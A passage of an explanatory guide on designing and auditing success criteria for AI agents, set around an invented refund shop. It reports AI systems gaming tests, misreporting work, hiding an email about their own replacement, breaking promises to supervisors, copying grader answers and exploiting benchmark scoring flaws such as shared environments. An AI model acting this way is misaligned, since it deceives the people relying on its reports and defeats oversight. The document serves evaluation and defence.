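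Kalai and colleagues also tested whether a stated rule would change what developers adopt. They had four models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This method lowered every model's score on plain accuracy (Gemini's fell from 0.71 to 0.61) but raised every model's score when there was a stated penalty of 1 per error (Gemini's rose from 0.46 to 0.55).

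But without the precaution, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so a model that always abstained would have scored higher. They mostly abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough to avoid negative scores.

### Do models follow the threshold?

The scheme assumes that a model can estimate its chance of being right and compare that estimate with t. There is some evidence that models can make the estimate. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that GPT-4o abstained less often when its calibrated confidence was higher, even with no stated threshold.

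The second part did much worse in a test in Moon's *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026). The main experiment used 12 versions of four small open models. At t = 0.75, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold, when they should have abstained more. A developer who saw only the 91% might have concluded that the models had become careful.

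Moon then moved the threshold out of the prompt. The model always answered and separately rated whether its answer was true. A program converted the rating into a probability, using a conversion fitted to questions with known answers, and withheld any answer whose probability was below t. At t = 0.5 this beat the "I abstain" line for all 12 versions. But a conversion fitted to one set of questions could fail on another, and in one such case the result at t = 0.75 was worse than never answering. Moon's models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the larger models in the 2026 study by Kalai and colleagues did respond to t, so the finding may not hold for current agents.

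One objection to this scheme, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, is that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model could do well on such tests and still bluff in ordinary use. Another is that a single penalty treats all errors alike, although a wrong lift capacity can do far more harm than a wrong acronym. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also points to a source of pressure to bluff besides benchmarks, which is training on human preferences, since people often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one.

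Clause R6 ties the refund agent's claim of success to the payment record, which the agent can look up. "Claim success only if you are 90% sure" would be a weak rule. The wording of the option to stop is also worth testing, since it mattered far more than the number in Moon's experiment.

### Permission to stop and orders not to cheat

An owner can also tell the agent that it may stop, or that it must not cheat, without changing the scoring. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested both instructions in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. They built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its user didn't want.

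| Setting | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Withholding the link to a rating form from rude customers more often than from friendly ones |
| Data entry | Inventing a summary of an article whose file is empty |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that suggests replacing the assistant itself more often than one about replacing a different assistant |
| Sales | Reaching a quota by recording an invalid sale |
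| Programming, easy and hard (two settings) | Passing every test, including one that expects a wrong answer |
| Multiple choice with the scoring revealed | Picking a wrong answer because the grader will reward it |
| Multiple choice between actions | Picking a bad action because it brings a high reward |

Every leading model tested gamed most of the settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. Average rates were highest in sales, easy programming and the multiple-choice questions with the scoring revealed.

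The researchers also compared four pairs of open-weight models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The later model gamed more in every pair, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. The average increase was 301% in the programming and data-entry settings and 43% in the others. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, because some earlier models struggled to get far enough in data entry to cheat. More thinking time had a weaker effect. All six models with adjustable effort gamed more at the high setting than at the low one, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error.

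Models were allowed to stop in the three settings where the task was impossible to do properly (data entry and the two programming settings). In data entry, the prompt told the model to skip any impossible article and summarise the others. Gaming fell to 7% for Grok 4 and below 3% for every other model. In programming, the model could end the session with a short message explaining why, which reduced gaming less. Across all three settings, permission to stop sharply reduced gaming by the OpenAI and xAI models, but the other models gamed about as much as before or slightly more.

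The data-entry result doesn't fit the payoff formula. The scoring program gave zero to any file without exactly three entries, so a model that skipped the empty article lost all its points. An invented summary would have scored 1, yet with permission the models almost never wrote one. Instructions can evidently influence a trained model even when the scoring rewards the opposite behavior. A model could also earn the point honestly by entering a note of 200 to 500 characters explaining that the article was missing.

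Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' second instruction named the exact behaviour to avoid, such as sharing the rating link only after pleasant conversations. This reduced gaming for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which already had a low rate. It nearly eliminated gaming in sales but made little difference in programming. The original sales prompt described the quota as the top priority and only instructed the model to "avoid" large discounts, so some models may have treated the limits as flexible until a stricter version used the word "never".

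The researchers expect weaker results in practice, because an owner can't forbid a trick she hasn't thought of. Their models date from 2025, and the settings don't include long projects, where an agent has more chances to skip work.

### Rewarding a separate confession

The shop's score has to reward both the work and a truthful report, and these goals can conflict. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment that scores the two separately. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers, a system message asks it for a second report, called a confession, in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer.

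A model that cheated therefore loses nothing by admitting it. Willison (2026) quotes four OpenAI researchers who compare this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in, collect a reward for doing so and keep the reward for the bad behaviour.

The separation also makes the detection threshold easier to meet. Suppose a confession earns 1 if the grader accepts it as true and 0 otherwise. Honesty then earns a higher expected reward whenever the grader accepts true admissions more often than false denials. For example, a grader that accepts 90% of true admissions is good enough even if it catches only 20% of false denials and accepts the other 80%.

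OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. The average chance that it broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%. As worded, this is a share of all answers, not of violations. If the model had broken instructions in 20% of its answers, it would have hidden or missed 22% of the violations.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labeled each sentence "(12)" or "(18)" without making the counts correct, then admitted in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

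Another experiment used a weak grader for both the answer and the confession. The model learned to exploit the grader in its answers, which scored higher while their accuracy fell. During the same training, its confessions became more honest, and it eventually admitted nearly all its violations. OpenAI suggests that a truthful account is usually easier to write than a consistent false one.

Confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it. A customer would still receive the false message about her refund, and somebody would have to read the confession and act on it. The model also can't confess a mistake it hasn't noticed, and OpenAI attributes almost all the missed violations to this kind of confusion. The experiment was small, and OpenAI tested its own method. If the shop later used confessions to lower the agent's score for its work, the agent would again be penalised for honesty.

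### A template for a partial-completion report

The template below combines the three parts of OpenAI's confession with the stated reason from the programming settings and the handover note in clause R9. It also includes what the agent covered, which incomplete reviews often leave out. In the invented example, a customer has returned a jumper and a scarf.

| Field | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Status: finished, partly finished or not done | Partly finished |
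| What the request required | Refunds for a jumper (£40) and a scarf (£25) |
| Done, with evidence | Submitted £40 for the jumper, payment reference 1187. Not yet confirmed. |
| Not done | The scarf |
| Reason: unable to do it, problem with the task or data, limit reached, or other | Problem with the data. The warehouse look-up failed twice, so it is unknown whether the scarf arrived. |
| Instructions not followed, and shortcuts taken | None |
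| Uncertain points | The customer's photo may show a different scarf |
| What the customer has been told | The jumper refund is on its way, and a colleague will check the scarf |
| Next step, and anything not to repeat | Staff to check the warehouse shelf. Do not resubmit the £40. |

A program can compare the "done" line with the payment record and check that the two lists together cover the whole request. Each item can then earn its own share of the point. If both items count equally, the jumper earns 0.5 once the payment completes, and the honest line about the scarf earns 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, for a total of 0.65. Finishing the scarf would add another 0.35, so the agent still has a reason to try. A false claim about the scarf would score −0.5 if the shop caught it, so the detection threshold stays at 35%.

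The owner should keep the form short, because staff will stop reading long ones. For a finished request, the agent only needs to fill in the first three fields and list any shortcuts it took.

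## Testing the criteria before use and auditing them afterwards

The invented shop now has a contract, a checking program, a rubric for written work and a score for honest handovers, and any of them may contain a mistake. Before she scores a real agent, the owner can find many of these mistakes by giving the graders work whose quality she already knows. The table lists six tests, roughly from least to most laborious.

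| Test | Invented example | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that does nothing | It leaves every request unanswered | It earns no points |
| Polished work that is wrong | A warm message confirms £40, but the provider sent £4 | The grader fails it |
| Correct work done in an unusual way | A member of staff, not a phone code, confirmed who the customer was | The grader passes it |
| A task that cannot be done | The payment system is switched off | A handover with a note earns 0.3, and "refunded" earns a penalty |
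| An agent that looks for flaws in the scoring | It tries to score well without issuing a correct refund | Every attempt fails |
| Reading trajectories | Priya reads 20 passes and 20 failures | She agrees with the grader |

### An agent that does nothing

An agent that returns an empty reply to every request takes minutes to build. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that such an agent passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, the ones where the right answer is to change nothing. An agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%, so it must have failed some of the tasks the empty agent passed, presumably by changing a booking it should have left alone.

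Other trivial agents expose other faults. One that copies the whole database into its answer would pass another 2% of the airline tasks, because for those tasks the benchmark only checks that the reply contains certain text. The shop's owner could also try an agent that closes every ticket with "Your refund is complete", which her old dashboard would have scored at 100%. An agent that hands every request to the staff should earn 0.3 only where clause R9 allows a handover. If it earns 0.3 every time, the grader isn't checking the conditions.

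The do-nothing test is part of the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. The checklist covers whether only an agent with the intended ability can do each task, whether a pass means that the agent did it, and whether developers disclose the remaining flaws when they publish results. Zhu and colleagues applied it to ten open-source benchmarks. They chose these from 17 agent benchmarks that leading developers had used between January 2024 and March 2025 or that had won academic awards, favouring popular ones that together covered every type of ability. Seven had flawed tasks, seven had graders that could give wrong results, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. The sample covers only well-known benchmarks from that period, and a test that a team writes in an afternoon has had much less scrutiny.

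### Polished work that is wrong

The owner prepares these cases by taking requests that the staff handled correctly and breaking one important thing in each, leaving the message, form and tone intact. The share of these cases that the grader passes is an estimate of its false accept rate.

Some graders let through work that nobody would call subtle. WebArena is a benchmark in which agents use websites, and one of its tasks asks how long a route takes. According to *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, it accepted the answer "45 + 8 minutes" when the correct answer was 63 minutes. (The sum doesn't even come to 63.)

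The wrong cases should differ from each other as much as real errors do. KernelBench tests programs for graphics chips on random inputs. It varied the numbers in those inputs but never their shape or their layout in memory, so it passed programs that would fail on other layouts. Zhu and colleagues estimated that this overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. Twenty test cases that all refund the wrong amount would leave the shop with the same kind of gap. The owner also needs cases of a refund to the wrong person, a refund paid twice, a payment that bounced, and a refusal that cites a rule the policy doesn't contain.

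A check can also test for a sign of the result instead of the result itself. CVE-Bench has agents attack websites with known weaknesses, and for one type of attack its grader searched a log for a trace that a successful attack would leave. An agent could leave that trace even if its attack failed. This flaw inflated scores by about 33 points until the developers used the checklist to repair it.

### Correct work done in an unusual way

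A grader that rejects good work is harder to notice, because people assume the agent failed. SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software problems described earlier, was one of the most widely used coding benchmarks for over a year before OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported how often this happened. OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any that they flagged. They found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of these 138 problems.

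In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required a detail missing from the description. For example, one set of tests required a particular function name, so correct solutions that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that nobody had asked for. One of these problems came from a change that repaired three faults in a mathematics program. The description mentioned only one fault but the tests checked all three, so models often failed after fixing only the one described.

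The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a model kept failing them. A test that rejects correct work is one reason a model would keep failing, so the figure can't be extended to the whole benchmark. The audit does establish a minimum of 82 problems (59.4% of 138), or about 16% of the benchmark's 500.

OpenAI advised developers to use SWE-bench Pro instead, but later audited that too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter checked the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests for all 731 public tasks, and flagged 286. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Human engineers, five to a task, reviewed the same tasks and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and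 withdrew its recommendation. Neither review covered the 445 unflagged tasks, so the counts exclude any broken tasks the filter missed. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, reports one person's audit of the full set, which found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguity or overly narrow tests.

The owner can ask her staff for odd but correct cases they remember. These cases are good for finding faults, but they would exaggerate the false reject rate for the same reason that OpenAI's 138 problems do, so she should estimate the rate from ordinary correct work.

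### A task that cannot be done

An impossible request tests whether an honest handover earns the 0.3 that the owner intended. It also helps reveal unexpected behavior, because any agent that passes must have done something unexpected. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that its reviewers considered almost impossible. For one problem, the tests required a setting that the description didn't mention. The model's reasoning mentioned which later version of the software had introduced it, so the model had probably learned about the setting in training.

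Scores on SWE-bench Pro are a similar warning, because they rose higher than the benchmark's flaws would seem to allow. The engineers judged about 34% of the tasks broken. For about 9% of tasks, the most common complaint was that the tests were too lax. In the other broken tasks, roughly 25% of the total, the tests or instructions would tend to make a correct solution fail, so a model that worked only from the instructions might be expected to stall near 75%. Yet the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The engineers may have been too harsh, or the models may have guessed well, but some models certainly had help from the projects' histories. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some of them copied solutions from those histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding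 test is broken*.

For every task that is supposed to be possible, the owner should keep a worked solution and confirm that the solution passes. Otherwise she may include an impossible task by accident and blame the agent for failing it. Zhu and colleagues recommend this check, preferably with a program that runs the solutions automatically.

### An agent that looks for flaws in the scoring

The first four tests find the faults the owner thinks of. A capable agent may find others, so she can ask such an agent to look for them.

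In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, reported doing this to eight well-known agent benchmarks. According to *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026), the agent solved none of the tasks but scored at or near 100% on six benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA (a test of general assistance), and 73% on OSWorld (a test of using a desktop computer).

In May, the team then published *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes BenchJack, a system that guides a coding agent through an audit of a benchmark. The agent first maps how the benchmark works, noting every point where the scoring program handles something that the tested agent controls. It then searches those points for eight kinds of flaw. Finally, it builds an attack that scores as high as possible without doing the tasks. The attack must go through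 the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions that a tested model would have, so if it scores high, an agent under test could do the same.

Wang and colleagues applied BenchJack to ten benchmarks that leading developers used regularly or that were among the newest coding tests. Its attacks reached near-perfect scores on nine. One of the nine was OSWorld, where the score in April had been 73%, so a failed attempt to break a benchmark is weak evidence that the benchmark is sound. BenchJack also listed 219 separate flaws. This count is less reliable than the scores because it depends on what BenchJack classified as a flaw, whereas anyone can check the scores by running the attacks.

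The most common serious flaws were structural. The agent and the scoring program shared an environment, or the scoring program trusted results that the agent could influence. Repairs to such benchmarks didn't last. After one round, the original attacks almost never worked, but when BenchJack searched again, the number of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. The others needed a redesign that kept the agent from influencing the scoring. Wang and colleagues repeated the cycle of searching and repairing three times on the four better-designed benchmarks. The exploitable share fell below 10% on all of them and to zero on two, WebArena and OSWorld.

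An agent that could cheat on nearly every task won't necessarily do so. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched past test logs at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards institute NIST. On SWE-bench Verified, where BenchJack could pass almost every task, they found that agents succeeded by looking up the answer in 0.1% of the logs and by gaming the tests in 0.2%. The highest rate was 4.8%, on CAISI's own version of CVE-Bench. These rates are lower bounds, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. BenchJack measures how much an agent could cheat if it looked for ways to do so, which matters more as agents get better at finding them.

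For the shop, the flaw-hunting agent should work on a copy of the system with no real money or customers. Its report should go to the owner and stay out of any folder the refund agent can read.

### Reading the passes as well as the failures

People naturally read the trajectories of failed runs to find out what went wrong. A passing grade can be wrong too, but nobody has a reason to read the trajectory of a passing run unless the procedure requires it.

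*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how CAISI, which had far too many transcripts to read by hand, gave each one to three different language models. The models also received the original score, the intended solution and a rubric of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what to count and what to ignore. Each model returned a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI counted a case as detected if the average confidence was at least 5, and people then checked every successful case of cheating that it reported.

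CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* advises starting with reviewer models that flag too much, because a person can discard a false alarm but can't recover a case the models missed. Cases where the models disagree are also useful because they often point to an unclear rule. Giving the models the intended solution made them much better at recognising an unintended one.

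This reading also exposed mistakes in CAISI's own instructions. In one cybersecurity test, the instructions forbade agents to look up further details of a software weakness. Taken literally, this banned downloading and inspecting the software's source code, which CAISI had not intended because a human researcher would reasonably do it. The new rule permits that and forbids looking up published analyses of the weakness. After such changes, the reviewer models raised fewer false alarms. Priya may find a similar problem in clause R6 if she sees the agent refusing to answer customers who wrote from a second email address.

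CAISI counts any solution that defeats the purpose of the measurement as cheating, regardless of what the model understood about the rules. CAISI's *Background* explains that a measurement's validity depends on whether the run violated the evaluator's intent. Reviewers therefore don't have to guess at a model's motives, but the number of cheating cases partly reflects how well the test was designed.

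Reading failed runs can reveal problems with the task as well as the agent. If agents fail a task that looks easy, the task may be impossible, and if they pass one that looks hard, there may be a shortcut. CVE-Bench's developers became suspicious when agents consistently passed one type of attack. They found an unintended route to the target, and success rates fell by 10% when they closed it. Failed runs also contain attempted shortcuts that didn't work. CAISI found that every model it had tested on a set of hacking puzzles tried to guess the secret answer to at least one of them, though no guess succeeded.

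A reader can judge the grader's verdict only if the record includes it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends storing what the grader received, the rubric it used and its decision alongside the agent's work. Without these records, Priya could see that a good refusal had failed but not whether the rubric was wrong or the grader had misread it.

### What grading errors do to a score

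The tests with known good and bad work give the owner two error rates, and she can use them to estimate how much work lies behind a score. Let c be the share of requests that the agent really completes, a the false accept rate and r the false reject rate. Then

score = c(1 − r) + (1 − c)a

Suppose the agent completes 60% of requests, and the grader passes 20% of bad work and fails 5% of good work. Good work that passes accounts for 0.6 × 0.95 = 57% of requests, and bad work that passes accounts for 0.4 × 0.2 = 8%, so the agent's score is 65%. About 88% of the passes (57 out of 65) are for good work.

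If the false accept rate rises to 60% and nothing else changes, the good work still contributes 57 points, but the bad work contributes 24, so the score climbs to 81%. The agent has done no more good work than before, and only about 70% of the passes went to good work. This can happen without any change to the grader, because training on the score teaches the agent to make more of the mistakes that get through.

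Turned round, the formula estimates the true completion rate:

c = (score − a) / (1 − a − r)

For a score of 65%, the formula gives 0.45 / 0.75, which is the correct 60%. But if the owner keeps using a false accept rate of 20% after it has risen to 60%, she will conclude from a score of 81% that the agent completes 81% of requests. She should measure the rate again whenever the agent changes.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of a. If the grader passes 10 of 50 bad cases, the estimate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%. For a score of 65%, that range puts the true completion rate between 52% and 64%. The agent's own mistakes may also be better or worse disguised than the 50 cases the owner invented, and adding more cases of the same kind won't remove that doubt.

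### Three results for one model

Once a reviewer finds cheating, someone has to decide how to count it. METR had to make this decision when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR reports a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model succeeds on in 50% of attempts. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the model attempted more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

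METR (2026) counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test or used a strategy the task disallowed. In some runs, for example, the model uncovered information about hidden tests. It cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. The same runs gave three very different results.

| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
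|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

Counting the cheating attempts as successes produces the score an unguarded grader would have given. Counting them as failures, METR's usual practice, measures what the model achieved within the rules, but it may understate the model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have succeeded without one. Leaving them out would give a fair estimate only if the model were equally likely to cheat on tasks it could do and tasks it couldn't. It also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval became so wide.

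METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It used other evidence, including benchmark scores OpenAI had shared, to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals. OpenAI had the right to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

The shop wants to know how many requests the agent handled properly, so a refund that broke clause R6 should count as a failure. She should leave out a run only when the shop caused the problem, such as when a test order was missing from the database. She should write this rule down before seeing any results, because someone who has just watched the score drop by 16 points will be tempted to find reasons to discard runs.

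### Auditing the refund agent

To estimate how often the agent goes wrong with real customers, the owner needs a random sample of finished work, because tests on prepared cases can't measure this. Suppose she goes back to the first month, before the new contract, when the agent marked 900 requests resolved. She draws 200 of them at random, and Priya compares each with the order and payment record. The refund is missing or wrong in 24 cases, an error rate of 12%.

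Another 200 requests would have given a slightly different number. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true error rates that fit the sample:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.12, n is 200, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, meaning that about 95 in 100 ranges calculated this way contain the true rate. The result is about 8% to 17%, which for all 900 requests is 74 to 155 customers. The true number was 108. The range is wide, but even its lower end is far too high for the owner to keep her old score.

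The 12% doesn't include good work that the grader rejected, so Priya should also check some of the requests that failed. If she takes cases from the top of the list, she may get simple requests from a quiet Monday. A program should draw the sample after the agent has finished, so that the agent can't know which cases she will check. The owner may also want every refund above £200 checked, since a few large mistakes could cost more than all the small ones. Priya should then report the large refunds separately so that the sample still represents the ordinary ones.

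After the new contract comes in, Priya may find no errors at all. This doesn't mean that there are none. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n random cases are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 300 cases contain no errors, the owner can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. With 30 error-free cases, the bound is about 10%. One error among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%, so a single error is not cause for alarm.

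The rule assumes Priya notices every error. If she catches only half of them, the bound after 300 clean cases is near 2%. The rule also assumes the agent stays the same throughout. At 30 cases a week, she needs ten weeks to reach 300, and if the shop switches to a new model in week six, she can learn little about it from the first five weeks.

### Faults that show up later

Some failures show up only after the audit. A customer may complain again after three weeks, or dispute the charge with her bank when the next statement arrives. The owner should link each later complaint to the original request and check how the grader scored that request. Complaints about requests that passed are the most useful, since they may reveal something the criteria leave out.

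Complaints take time to come in, so she has to compare requests of the same age. Suppose 2% of the customers whose requests the agent finished in March complained again within 7 days, and 5% within 30 days. If April's 7-day figure is 3%, she should compare it with March's 2%, and April may be worse even though 3% is below March's 30-day figure. With 1,000 requests a month, the difference could be chance, so she might read April's 30 complaints before drawing conclusions.

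Priya still needs the random sample to measure how often the agent fails, but complaints can show her kinds of failure she didn't know to look for. If the pass rate rises from month to month while complaints about passed requests also rise, the criteria are probably becoming a worse measure of what customers need. Courty and Marschke used a similar sign to detect gaming in job training.

### When to revise the contract

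If a request passed and the money went to a stranger, the owner should stop the agent from paying refunds of that kind and repair the clause the same day. She can collect lesser faults for the monthly sign-off. It helps to decide in advance how many errors justify changing the rules, such as three wrong verdicts of the same kind in a month, because otherwise every awkward case starts an argument about whether to change them.

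The contract can also become wrong without being edited. OSWorld's browser tasks relied on real websites, and 13 of 46 tasks broke as those sites changed. Zhu and colleagues found that the broken tasks led the benchmark to understate a leading open-source agent's performance by 28 percentage points. The shop should therefore repeat its tests when the returns policy, payment provider or ticket system changes. It should also repeat them for a new model, which may find shortcuts that the old one missed.

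Sometimes a measure stops being informative. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and this slowdown led OpenAI to ask whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tests. If every version of the refund agent replies within 24 hours, the owner can keep that deadline as a requirement but stop using it to choose between versions.

Revising the contract makes old and new scores hard to compare. Suppose the agent scored 65% in June, and 58% in July under a stricter contract. If the owner regrades the June sample under the new contract and it scores 55%, the agent has probably improved. She can do this only if she kept the June work and gave each version of the contract a number and a date. The same record should include the test conditions. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without,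 and discovered this only by reading their published transcripts.

Each repair needs its own test, because many of the benchmark repairs that Wang and colleagues tried failed at the next attempt to get around them. The owner should save the case that exposed each fault and run all the saved cases whenever she changes the contract, the grader or the agent. She should also keep writing new cases, because a set that never changes will eventually test only for the shop's old mistakes.

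## Using the criteria as a training reward

The owner of the invented shop now knows roughly how far to trust her scores for one agent. Training on those scores changes the agent and tends to leave it with whatever mistakes the grader accepts.

### How a score becomes a habit

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each score with the rest of the group:

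advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes an attempt's actions more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely.

Suppose the payment system is down, and a flaw in the shop's checking program makes it treat a time-out as a completed payment. In seven of eight attempts at one request, the refund agent honestly hands the request over to staff and gets a reward of 0.3. In the eighth, it falsely claims the refund went through and gets a reward of 1. The group average is 0.39, so the false claim has an advantage of about 2.6 and each handover about −0.4. Training therefore makes honest handovers less likely, even though the owner gave them a positive score.

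The false claim then turns up more often in later groups, and training reinforces it again. In a simple model of this process, each update multiplies the odds of the false claim by the same factor. If the agent starts by making the claim in 1 of 1,000 attempts and the factor is 1.5, it makes the claim in half of its attempts after 17 updates and in 99.9% after 34.

Models can learn to cheat about as fast in real training runs. In *Steering RL Training*, a study published on the Alignment Forum, a Qwen model could either solve programming problems or overwrite the function that tested its answers. It learned to cheat within about 80 to 100 steps in every observed run, and then did so 79% of the time. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests and hinted at ways to cheat. In the runs where the model learned to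 cheat, it did so almost 100% of the time by the end.

Other runs in the same experiment never learned to cheat. If no attempt uses a loophole, training can't reinforce its use, so a developer who sees no cheating in a single run may just have been lucky.

A model that has learned to exploit some loopholes can also exploit new ones. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports on two models fine-tuned on examples of exploits and then tested on 13 types not in the training set. When not prompted to look for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B used them in about 25% of cases and Qwen 3 32B in under 5%.

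An agent with a memory can pick up such a habit even if its parameters never change. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), three models played series of ten Wordle games in which they could cheat by finding the hidden solution. They often took several games to find it, but a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again. If the refund agent keeps notes from one request to the next, the owner should read the notes too.

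### Why a good measure can be a bad reward

If the time-out flaw affects 1 in 1,000 attempts, it adds at most 0.1 points to the score of an agent that isn't learning. A test of 50 attempts has about a 5% chance of including at least one case, so the owner could reasonably ignore the flaw in testing. But a training run of 10,000 attempts would include about ten cases even if the agent never changed, and each time the agent is rewarded for exploiting the flaw, it becomes more likely to do so again.

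False rejections can also distort training. Suppose the grader wrongly fails refunds where a staff member confirmed the customer's identity. An agent that isn't being trained loses a few points, but one trained on those grades may learn to send every customer a phone code.

The pattern of a grader's errors can matter more than their number. Random errors in 15% of cases mostly slow training down, because they don't favour any one behaviour, but errors in only 1% of cases steer the agent towards a trick if they always reward it.

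### Do models trained this way cheat more?

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step work, such as searching logs and building data pipelines, that could be done honestly or through shortcuts. In one task, the agent had to find certain records in a 50 MB log, which took about eight tool calls to do honestly. OpenAI's o3 instead found a grader file and copied the answers from it in two calls.

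Of two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V3 took shortcuts in 0.6% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. They share an architecture and their pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. After that, V3 learned mainly from examples of good answers, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning because, as Thaman acknowledges, the two models differ in everything that came after pretraining. Reinforcement learning may have taught R1-Zero to cheat, or the examples may have taught V3 not to, in which case R1-Zero cheats partly because it wasn't trained on them. A cleaner test would train two copies of a model on the same examples, then use reinforcement learning on only one.

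The counts are also small. The sample sizes imply roughly 275 scored runs per model, which means about 2 shortcuts for V3 and 38 for the other model. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the breakdown by type of task is less trustworthy. It shows a rate above zero for V3 in all four types, although two shortcuts could fall in at most two of them.

The other models mostly fit the same pattern. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.9%, while its reasoning models, which rely more heavily on reinforcement learning, scored between 6.8% and 11.8%. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were also trained with reinforcement learning, scored zero. So the behavior the training rewards, and whatever the training is combined with, must also matter.

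When Thaman made the honest solution harder and left the shortcuts unchanged, every model took the shortcuts more often. The rates for the two Claude models rose from zero to 1.8% and 1.2%, although increases that small could be chance for any single model. An owner who tests her agent on easy refunds may underestimate how often it will cheat on hard ones.

### Learning what the grader wants

A trained model may learn particular tricks, or it may learn more generally to work out what the grader rewards and do that. It is hard to tell from a score whether a model has learned to please the grader or to help the user, because both lead to the same behavior whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

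*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model cares more about what its grader rewards or what its developer's leadership wants. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The second copy's documents swapped these preferences. If the first copy then tries harder than the second to finish the task at the expense of honesty, the model cares more about the grader's preference than the leadership's.

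In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could finish its programming task only with that tool. The researchers ran the test on an early and a late version of o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader "wants completion" | Broke it when the grader "wants honesty" | Gap |
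|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke the promise at about the 87% rate shown in the table before it was given any of the documents. It may have already assumed that graders want finished tasks, so the first set of documents added nothing new.

Højmark and colleagues ran similar tests with matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, where neither choice is better. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during training. Its choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership, which makes it less likely that the later version had just absorbed the documents better. But the trend was weak or mixed on two of the four main coding evaluations, and the tests used versions of o3 that OpenAI didn't release.

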